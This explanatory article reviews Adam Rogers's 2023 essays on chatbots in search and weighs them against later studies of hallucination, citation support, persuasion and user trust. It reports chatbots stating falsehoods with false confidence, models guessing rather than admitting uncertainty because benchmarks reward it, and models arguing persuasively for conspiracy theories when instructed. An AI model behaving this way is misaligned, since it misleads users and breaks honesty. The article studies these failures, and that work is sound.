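# Adam Rogers's criticism of chatbots and AI hype in Business Insider

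## Who is Adam Rogers, and what did he write about chatbots?

Adam Rogers is an American science journalist who was senior tech correspondent at the news site Business Insider until May 2025. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote three essays there about chatbots, programs that hold a conversation and answer questions in fluent prose. Rogers thought chatbots were unreliable and that people would believe them anyway, and he was alarmed that Google and Microsoft planned to build them into their search engines. The essays are rude and often funny, and they make claims about search, belief and machine intelligence that are specific enough to check against later events.

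He came to chatbots from science reporting. He spent nine years at Newsweek covering science, technology and medicine, and then 18 at the technology magazine Wired, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism that announced his move to Business Insider. The announcement carries no date, and two conference biographies disagree by a year about when he started at Wired: Sched's *Adam Rogers* gives 2003 and ScienceWriters' *Adam Rogers* gives 2004. Either way, Business Insider probably hired him in 2021 or 2022. (The site called itself plain "Insider" from 2021 to the end of 2023, so that was its name when the chatbot essays appeared.)

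Rogers often looks for the science behind a small oddity. At Wired he explained why people disagreed about whether a dress in a photograph was blue or white. Roush (2025), in *Senior tech correspondent Rogers among the BI layoffs*, called that article one of the most-read stories on the internet. Rogers won a science journalism award in 2011 for a feature about a black fungus covering a Canadian whiskey warehouse. His books are *Proof: The Science of Booze* (2014), a bestseller, and *Full Spectrum: How the Science of Color Made Us Modern* (2021). At Business Insider he wrote about LED streetlights that turned purple, probably because of a manufacturing error, and about the ideas of the people who run Silicon Valley. Roush mentions an article on the many writings of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one that linked the technology industry's rightward turn to the thinking of the investor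 Peter Thiel.

Rogers's two chatbot essays of February 2023 are more like his piece about the dress than a product review. He started with a puzzle and drew on computer scientists, a political scientist, a sociologist and some old philosophy to explore it. He ran no tests and had no inside story from Google, so the essays' quality depends mostly on the research and interviews behind them. They also include a fair amount of speculation, which he labels as such.

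### The launches of February 2023

Google announced its chatbot Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Both were reacting to the popularity of ChatGPT, which Fortune (2023) said that week had caused the rush to bring the new products to market. Baidu, the largest search engine in China, also announced a chatbot.

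Microsoft, which had recently announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, was now adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. According to The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, Bing would still show its usual results, with an AI summary of the relevant information in a box beside them, and would also get a separate chatbot. In a demonstration, the system made a shopping list from a week of planned meals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "It is a new day in search." Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised features that would condense complex information and several points of view into something easy to understand.

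At that point, only a small group of testers had access to Bard, Scientific American reported, while Bing's version was more widely available but had a waiting list for full access. Rogers therefore based his first essay on announcements, early demonstrations and what researchers already knew about the underlying technology.

That technology is the large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. To answer a user's question, the program does the same calculation on the question, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers turn a model into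 a chatbot by training it further on examples of good replies.

That basic procedure does not include checking whether a sentence is true. Often this does no harm, because people have written the true sentence many times. For example, "Neil" is the most likely next word after "The first person to walk on the Moon was". But suppose someone asks where a forgotten nineteenth-century chemist was born. The training text may contain almost nothing about him, but a vast number of sentences in which "was born in" comes before the name of a town. The model can still name a town, in the same tone as its answer about the Moon.

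Researchers call this a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Rogers wrote that the bots are "liable to just make stuff up". He cited a team at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned in 2022 that a sentence's likelihood does not reliably show whether it is correct. Better models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 40% more likely to give factual answers, and Fortune (2023) noted that it might still invent information.

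Rogers's own description is less precise than this. In the search essay, he described a language model as software that pulls related words out of a huge database. A model on its own does not look anything up while it writes; it stores what it retains of its training text in those internal numbers. The error does little to weaken his argument, since neither description includes a step for checking facts. A chatbot inside a search engine can look up search results, which one might expect to fix the problem.

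The first demonstrations contained errors. Within days of Microsoft's event, the AI researcher Dmitri Brereton found that the new Bing had made up numbers when summarising company earnings reports and recommended bars in Mexico City that did not exist. Google had already embarrassed itself with an advertisement in which Bard got an answer wrong. Semafor reported that Microsoft was soon limiting its chatbot to reduce strange replies, and noted the public's fascination with a bot that professed love and angrily denied basic facts.

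### The essays

Rogers wrote the first essay in the week of the announcements and the second a week later. The third followed later in the year.

- The search essay (week of 6 February 2023): chatbots would make search worse, because they replace a page of competing sources with one confident answer that the reader has no good way to judge.
- *ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we're suckers for trusting it* (2023) (week of 13 February): people will believe chatbots they know to be unreliable, because the answers sound authoritative and having an explanation feels good even when the explanation is wrong.
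- The essay on GPT-4's reading (2023): it concerns the books that GPT-4 had memorised, meaning that it had stored passages closely enough to reproduce them, and it builds on research by Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*.

Rogers wrote the con-artist essay. Matt Turner (2023), then Insider's editor in chief for business, presented its argument under Rogers's name in a Sunday newsletter. The search essay circulates without a byline, but there is good indirect evidence that Rogers wrote it too. The con-artist essay opens with him recalling that he had "fretted" about the new chatbots a few days after the announcements, which fits the search essay. The search essay also mentions an article its author wrote a year earlier about why online search is so bad. 99% Invisible, a podcast about design, recommends an article on that subject, "Why Search Sucks", and credits it to Adam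 Rogers of Insider.

"Why Search Sucks" shows that Rogers was already dissatisfied with Google before he wrote the later essays. It describes the problems with search at length, including how hard people find it to search their own email. In the con-artist essay, he calls online search a "nonstop battle" against spam, junk pages written to rank highly, and the needs of advertisers. He worried that chatbots would make a flawed tool worse while people went on trusting it.

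The second essay is harsher than the first. It describes chatbots as "lying dumbasses" and "bullshit engines", and the newsletter describes them as liars. This is not literally true, because a liar knows the truth and hides it. Rogers knew this, having acknowledged in the search essay that chatbots do not lie on purpose because they do not understand what they are saying. His complaint about how they present their answers still holds. People who are guessing usually let it show, but these programs gave invented answers and accurate ones with the same assurance.

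### Money and the press

Rogers's criticism of AI hype was aimed at what Google and Microsoft promised about their own products. Other critics of "AI hype" often mean the valuations of AI companies or the credulity of reporters. Rogers had little to say about either, and no essay of his on an AI bubble or on press coverage of AI has come to light.

Rogers mentions the stock market only once, in the con-artist essay, where he wrote that Google's stock valuation "took a multibillion-dollar hit" after the Bard advertisement. He gave no exact sum. Semafor also described a loss of billions in market value. Rogers brings up the fall to show how quickly the chatbots had proved unreliable, but the evidence for that is the advertisement itself. The share price adds drama but no further evidence. One wrong answer shows that Bard could be wrong and that Google had failed to catch it, and the fall in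 share price shows what investors feared about Google's position. Neither shows how often Bard was wrong or whether AI companies were worth their price, and Rogers does not claim that they do.

Rogers comments on the press only once, in an aside quoted in Turner's newsletter: "I, and 10,000 other reporters, have been telling you for weeks" that chatbots are liars, something AI researchers had known for years. He counted himself among a crowd of reporters giving the same warning, rather than attacking journalists as gullible, and he was puzzled that the warning seemed to make no difference. The second essay starts from that puzzle.

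### The layoff

Business Insider laid Rogers off on 29 May 2025, the day it announced that it was cutting 21% of its staff. Ponsford (2025) estimates in *Why Business Insider is axing 100-plus staff and who is leaving* that this came to at least 100 people. Reporters covering technology, entertainment, the environment and personal finance were among the hardest hit. That summer Rogers hosted the official podcast for FX's *Alien: Earth*, a television series whose characters include artificially intelligent robots.

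Barbara Peng, the chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a memo to staff. PR Daily's *Business Insider goes 'all in on AI'* quotes her as saying that business models were "under pressure" and distribution was "unstable". The site would cut back on subjects that had once done well on other platforms but no longer brought in meaningful readership. It would also drop most of its e-commerce business, which depended on search traffic and earned commissions on products that readers bought. Peng also said that the company was going "all in on AI" and wanted every employee to use a business version of ChatGPT.

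Ponsford added falling advertising revenue to the list, along with a change of strategy from mass traffic to paying subscribers. Traffic had halved, from around 160 million visitors a month in 2020 to around 80 million in the first half of 2025. He blamed the drop on changes to Google's ranking algorithm and Facebook's retreat from working with news publishers, and did not list chatbots as a cause.

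The American staff union called the announcement "tone deaf". It said this was the third round of layoffs in three years and that its members were again suffering because of the "strategic failures" of the company's leadership. In Britain, where 23 more people were at risk of redundancy, a spokesperson for the union members said that "AI will never replace journalists".

None of the accounts reports that AI took over Rogers's work or that his opinions about chatbots played any part in the decision to cut his job. The cuts also affected people on the other side of the AI debate. Ponsford's list of those leaving includes Malorie Gokey, the director of learning and development, who had created the company's AI training program.

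## Why did he think chatbots would make search worse?

Rogers based the search essay on a distinction search researchers make between known-item and exploratory searches. In a known-item search, someone wants one specific fact or page. His examples were the most popular dog breed and Madonna's age, and he was content for a machine to answer such questions in a sentence. In an exploratory search, the person doesn't yet know what to ask. They may be wondering which phone to buy or what the Thirty Years' War was about. They type a few words, find better search terms in the results, and try again.

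A single answer is enough for a question about Madonna's age, but Rogers thought it would ruin the search about the war, because there the person searching helps sort the sources. A page of Google results mixes good sources with bad. Years of practice have taught people to skip the pages that look unreliable and open the ones that look sound, often without knowing how they can tell. A chatbot does this sorting before the reader sees anything, which leaves the reader little but the prose to judge.

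Rogers supposed that his readers took decent writing as a sign of some expertise, and links and quotations as a sign of research. A chatbot nearly always writes competently, and it can supply links and quotations, whether or not its answer is right. "However wrong they are, they'll sound right," he wrote. He also expected the answers to oversimplify, even when the chatbot drew on the same pages as an ordinary search.

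Rogers claimed both that chatbots will often be wrong and that readers will lose the means of noticing. Either claim could be true without the other. A page of links could contain more falsehoods than a chatbot's answer and still serve the reader better, provided the reader can tell the good links from the bad.

### The ivermectin answer

His main example came from a user of the social network Mastodon, who had tried a demonstration of a language model that Microsoft had trained on bioscience papers. The user asked it whether ivermectin, a drug for treating parasites, works against COVID-19. The model answered "yes", but ivermectin is not effective against COVID-19. Rogers pointed out that this was a known-item search, which should have been the easy kind.

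An ordinary search would probably have turned up a health agency's warning, reports of clinical trials, and perhaps a site promoting the drug. A reader could have compared them and seen which looked trustworthy. Some medical papers reported a benefit, while larger trials found none, and a reader given only the answer "yes" would not learn of that disagreement.

The example is weak evidence, because it is one question put to one demonstration of a specialised model, not to Bing or Bard. The reply was also a single word, which is hardly fluent prose. But it does illustrate the fault that worried Rogers, a wrong answer given with no source and no sign of doubt.

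### What Google's researchers had proposed

Rogers saw the new chatbots as part of an old argument about whether to work through competing accounts or let an authority summarise them. He thought Google had long favoured the authority. Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, said in 2011 that search should "literally compute the right answer". Four Google researchers, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), set out a detailed version of the idea in *Rethinking Search*.

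Metzler and colleagues wanted a search engine to answer like an expert, because choosing among a list of results puts a "significant cognitive burden" on the user. Language models could already write answers, but they called the models "dilettantes" whose knowledge is "skin deep". Their reason was that a model trained on sequences of words learns which words go together but not which document they came from. It can learn that the sky is blue without recording whether that came from a physics textbook or a poem, so it cannot cite its evidence or give more weight to the textbook.

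Their remedy was a "corpus model", trained on the connections between words and documents and between documents, as well as between words. A conventional search engine indexes pages, retrieves candidates and ranks them. The corpus model would replace all those stages and could produce references along with its sentences.

They used "domain expert" to mean a system whose answers match a human expert's in quality, whether or not it understands anything. Its answers would cite authoritative sources, avoid the biases of the training text, represent a range of perspectives, and use language the reader can follow. In one of their examples, a user asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant pages, and a language model on its own returns a coherent paragraph with no indication of how authoritative it is. The system they imagined would set out the evidence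 on both sides, with references.

Rogers reported most of this list and thought it would be extremely hard to achieve. The researchers largely agreed, and expected that even measuring answer quality would be a difficult research problem. Rogers left out their disclaimer that the paper was a research proposal and not a roadmap for any Google product. Because of that disclaimer, the paper is weaker evidence of the company's plans than he suggests.

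The two sides also want much the same things from an answer, including visible sources and competing views. But Metzler and colleagues consider choosing among results a burden on users, while Rogers thinks it protects them. The computer scientists outside Google whom he had interviewed for "Why Search Sucks" agreed with him, and he summed up their advice as "Don't do it."

### Could the companies fix it?

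Rogers noted that Bing was keeping its ordinary links, and he accepted that Google and Microsoft could eventually get better at separating fact from fiction. But he doubted they would, because if algorithms were any good at spotting misinformation, the QAnon conspiracy theory and vaccine denial would have had fewer followers.

This is the weakest step in the essay. The algorithms that helped QAnon spread were largely social media recommendation systems built to hold people's attention. Their failure to suppress falsehoods is poor evidence about a system built to answer questions. People also keep believing conspiracy theories after seeing them corrected, so the beliefs could survive even a very good detector of falsehoods.

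The best reply to Rogers is that the products have changed. A chatbot with live search sends queries to a search engine, retrieves passages from the results, uses them to write an answer, and attaches links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It provides much of what Metzler and colleagues wanted without their corpus model. The underlying models have also improved greatly since 2023. If the new design works, errors like the ivermectin one should be rare, and a reader who doubts an answer can open the source.

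### How often the answers are wrong

Chatbots with live search did badly in early tests. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight products excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The products were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that more than 60% of the answers to the 1,600 queries were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok-3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

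These were known-item searches, so the chatbots were failing at the kind of search Rogers thought suited a single answer. However, the researchers had deliberately picked excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, which guaranteed that ordinary search would look good by comparison. Some publishers had also blocked the chatbots' crawlers, which explains why a chatbot might not find an article, but not why it would invent an answer.

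The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more natural questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, most commonly with sourcing (31%), while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the rest. The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the rate of significant problems in answers to its own questions had since fallen from 51% to 37%.

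The EBU's results by question partly support Rogers's distinction. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. But they also found them in 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", which requires only one fact. The death toll kept changing, so a question's difficulty may depend as much on how settled the facts are as on how many the reader wants.

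Newer models do better. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories and put them to GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two versions of Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Scores averaged only 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, and fell by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer in their own words. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, GPT-5's accuracy dropped to 19%, while Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at 70%.

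Most of these errors were failures of search. In 39% of the wrong answers, the system had found no sufficiently relevant page, and in another 33% it had used a different source on the same topic. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site, but the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%. A system that finds the right page nearly always reads it correctly. Failing to find the right page is a different fault from the one Rogers described, but a reader would struggle to tell them apart because the figure is presented confidently either way.

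Accuracy also depends heavily on what one counts, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error than a multiple-choice answer does. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error.

Testing Rogers's claim would require comparing a chatbot with an ordinary page of search results on equal terms, which none of these tests does. The closest is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026). NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. They put the questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four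 search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that they failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, more than twice the rate, even though NPR let a results page pass if a single relevant link did not simply repeat the falsehood. The test used only 15 stories, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the chatbots usually spotted the sort of misinformation that Rogers thought algorithms could not spot. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his own field.

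However, the AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links, which favours Rogers's view. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed on most of the queries for which they appeared. Rogers was writing about AI inside a search engine, and these summaries are the form of it that people see without choosing to.

His worry about oversimplification has some support too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But several models presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

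### Do the links help?

Links restore some of what Rogers feared readers would lose, if the linked pages support what the chatbot wrote. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and broke the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims: they conflicted with 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7%.

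The AI company Oumi got a much worse result in a test for the New York Times that used difficult factual questions. Of the Gemini 3 Overviews it assessed, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Accuracy had improved since Gemini 2 a few months before, but The Decoder reports that the links failed to back up 56% of the correct answers, up from 37%.

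Google objected that the questions were unlike what people search for. Oumi also sells AI tools, including ones for detecting hallucinations. It used AI models as judges, and people checked a small sample of the results. Its questions were harder than Xu's, and it checked each claim only against the passages that Google had linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues collected whole pages. Those differences probably account for much of the gap.

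Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were, on average, more credible than those in the ordinary results beside them, which counts against Rogers. But a source's credibility had little bearing on whether the overview's claims were faithful to it. A reader who trusts an overview because it links to a respectable site is relying on the kind of sign that Rogers said chatbots could fake.

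Few readers check the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary. Some of that difference could arise because searches that trigger summaries tend to be longer and phrased as questions. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, with no gain in users' satisfaction. Chatbot users may be a little more likely to check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

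Pew's 15% figure is also a problem for Rogers, because even without a summary, most visits to a results page ended without a click on any result. The careful searcher in his essay, who opens the sound-looking pages in new tabs, was already in the minority. The list may still have protected people somewhat, since they can compare headlines and snippets without clicking, but Rogers probably overestimated how much checking AI would displace.

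### Why models still guess

Rogers thought chatbots made errors because they repeat what they have absorbed without understanding it, and some of it is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech later gave a more specific explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argued that some errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose a model had to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, from a pile with equal numbers of each. The proof shows that

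error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting,

after two corrections that are small for facts such as birthdays. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct spellings from mistakes. Birthdays follow none, and a model that has hardly seen a person's birthday cannot sort the true date from the other 364. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage.

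A model that lacks a fact could reply "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the next stage, in which developers refine models and compare them on standard tests. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by replying "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that gives that reply when it is uncertain. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

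They say the analysis also covers models that search the web. Searching leaves a model with less to guess, but it still tends to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

They propose changing how the main tests are scored so that models are no longer penalized for admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, the 20% guess would score minus 0.6 on average, and a model would do better not to answer. On this account, the false confidence Rogers complained of comes partly from how companies train and grade their models, and a model could hedge more often without understanding the world in his sense. At least one company's product already declined often. In the Tow Center test, Copilot declined more questions than it answered, though it should have been able to answer them because its crawler was allowed to access every article.

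## Why did he think people would believe chatbots they knew to be unreliable?

In his con-artist essay for Business Insider on 16 February 2023, Rogers asked why anyone would believe chatbots. He assumed that people know "from the get-go" that the bots are deeply flawed, but predicted that they would act on the bots' answers anyway.

Rogers suggested that chatbots would gain authority from Google's name, that their prose would seem human, that people enjoy having an explanation, and that people are lazy. He admitted that these explanations were speculation, and noted that philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists do not agree on what a belief is, let alone on why some things are easier to believe than others.

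Most of these reasons explain how a chatbot might fool somebody. A person who trusts an answer because it came from Google, or because it reads well, may not realise it could be wrong. Only laziness really explains why someone who knows the chatbot is unreliable would use its answer anyway, and Rogers called that his biggest worry.

### Google's name and a human voice

Research on misinformation had mostly looked at propaganda and social media. Rogers thought people would find an answer from Google more credible than a Facebook post because they already treated Google as a trusted arbiter. Joe Vitriol, a political scientist at Lehigh University who studies disinformation, told him that naive users might assume a bot has "credibility that human actors don't have".

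But Vitriol also expected people to treat a chatbot like any other source and accept whatever fits their existing opinions. If he was right, Google's name may matter less than Rogers feared, because people would choose what to believe from a chatbot much as they already chose among links.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of a trusted name. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI and found that researchers had barely studied branded chatbots. They do mention a legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, that resembles Rogers's example of a traveller misled about a flight. A tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

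Rogers's idea about human-sounding prose has better support. He noted that the bots write as "I" although there is no person there, and expected that to make their answers "feel that much truer". In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants had a chatbot with a warm conversational style and others a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot were more likely to agree with its wrong answers.

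### The pleasure of an explanation

Rogers took his most unusual idea from a 1998 paper, "Explanation as Orgasm", by the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik. Duncan Watts, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had recommended it to him for a story about conspiracy theories. Gopnik distinguishes wondering why something happens (the "hmm") from the satisfaction of having an explanation (the "aha"). She compares that satisfaction to orgasm, which rewards people for reproducing but can occur without reproduction.

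In Gopnik's account, the pleasure is useful because it drives people to work out what causes what. Rogers was more interested in how it can mislead. People on psychedelic drugs may feel that everything makes sense without being able to say how, and an idea that seemed brilliant in a dream can turn out to be gibberish the next morning. Rogers thought a chatbot's answer might produce the same feeling and so end a person's curiosity too early.

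This explanation is plausible, but Gopnik's paper predates chatbots and cannot show that they have this effect. The explanation also fits some of Rogers's examples badly, because someone who asks when a flight leaves just wants a time and feels little "aha" on getting it.

Watts, who teaches a course called Explaining Explanations, told Rogers he did not believe there was any consensus on which explanations people find satisfying. Some research suggests that people prefer simple explanations, while other studies point to detailed ones. A meta-analysis of 61 papers found that storytelling helps on emotional subjects, but that people prefer plain facts on public policy.

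Later experiments give Rogers's guess some support. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which adding explanations to an AI's answers made people rely on the answers more, correct or not. People also rated those answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions, but adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

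People can also feel that a chatbot has helped them more than it has. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Liang and colleagues that compared Bing Chat with ordinary Bing search on 24 tasks. Participants felt more successful with the chatbot but did no better or worse. They also put in less effort with it, so their preference for it was reasonable.

### The Stanford experiment

Rogers's main evidence was a preprint that Stanford researchers had posted a few days before Google and Microsoft made their announcements. The researchers later published the work in full as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments in November and December 2022, a total of 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one short message.

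The policies were a ban on smoking in public places in the first experiment and an assault weapons ban in the second. In the third, each participant read about a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote the AI messages. Members of the public wrote competing messages for the first two experiments, and those in the first could win a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. Control groups read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing.

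Compared with the control groups, the AI messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban, 1.8 for the assault weapons ban and about 3 for the other policies. The human messages raised it by 3.4 and 2.4 points in the two experiments that included them, so neither kind was clearly more persuasive. These effects are small, but Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) pointed out that a few points could matter across a whole electorate.

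Rogers wrote that people who preferred the chatbot's articles had complained that the human ones relied too much on anecdote and imagery, but each participant read only one message, so nobody compared the two. People who read an AI message rated its author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than readers of a human message rated theirs. Bai and colleagues think these impressions may explain some of the persuasion, but warn that their analysis cannot establish the cause. Rogers was more confident, and concluded that sounding less human made the AI easier to believe.

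That conclusion also fits poorly with his suggestion that chatbots persuade by sounding human. The AI messages almost never used the word "I" but worked about as well as the human-written ones.

The experiment shows that a language model in 2022 could argue for a policy about as well as an ordinary person, and that readers took its style as a sign of knowledge. It does not show that people believe false answers. Bai and colleagues chose not to test misinformation, for ethical reasons, and someone who becomes three points more supportive of a carbon tax after reading a good argument for it may have learned something. It also does not show that people trust machines they know to be unreliable. About 94% of those who read an AI message in the second experiment thought a human had written it, so they could hardly have been deferring to a chatbot or to Google.

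### Chatbots that argue for false things

Later experiments did test falsehoods, with people who knew they were talking to an AI. The first results, from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in 2024, were encouraging. They showed that conversations with a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This counts against the idea that chatbots mainly spread error, and suggests that people will give up a satisfying explanation when they hear good arguments against it.

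Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether chatbots could do the reverse. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

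| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the chatbots were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, unless the researchers told them to be accurate. In the first experiment, people also rated the arguments for the theory higher than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the chatbot that promoted it. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check facts during a conversation. Rogers had written that it would not matter to believers whether a chatbot was telling the truth or hallucinating, and these results come close to confirming this.

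However, these chatbots had been instructed to mislead. A search chatbot that sometimes gets a fact wrong does not spend several minutes arguing for a falsehood, so its mistakes may be much less convincing. Product design also matters. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories effectively, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

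The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell to almost six points below where it had started. That drop would be unexpected if people did not care whether an answer was true.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive through experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word AI message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another. This suggests that the Stanford experiment, which used only short messages, understated how persuasive chatbots can be.

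The researchers told the models to try different strategies, and providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that chatbots persuaded voters with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. These later findings support Rogers's emphasis on the evidence-based tone of the Stanford messages.

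The models were less accurate when they supplied more facts. Across all the conversations, 81% of their claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the models did not persuade people by lying. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims, so the models seem less like con artists than Rogers's title suggests.

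### Do people know, and do they care?

Rogers was right that most users know chatbots make mistakes. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots at least monthly, and 81% said they had received inaccurate information from one in the past 30 days. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked the answers, while 39 never did. The rest checked sometimes, often to be sure for themselves or before telling someone else, and 39% said high stakes prompted them to check.

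People who sometimes check a chatbot's answers care about accuracy, but checking only helps if they can tell which answers to check. Warren and colleagues tested whether people can, using another 5,151 chatbot users. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong. One advised watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high.

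On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. A sign that the chatbot was highly confident, rather than unconfident, raised the rating by about as much as being right did. This is good evidence for Rogers's claim that readers would struggle to distinguish a wrong answer from a right one. Once participants learned that an answer was wrong, though, their trust in the chatbot collapsed. They seem to have missed the errors, not shrugged them off. (They were judging somebody else's question from a screenshot, so they may have been less careful than they would be about their own medicine.)

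Yazan and colleagues let participants check answers on the web and recorded the sites they visited, but some people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mostly on how they already felt about chatbots, not on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. That looks like the laziness Rogers described, but the researchers paid only 10 pence per question, and a person might reasonably take less trouble over a quiz than over a flight.

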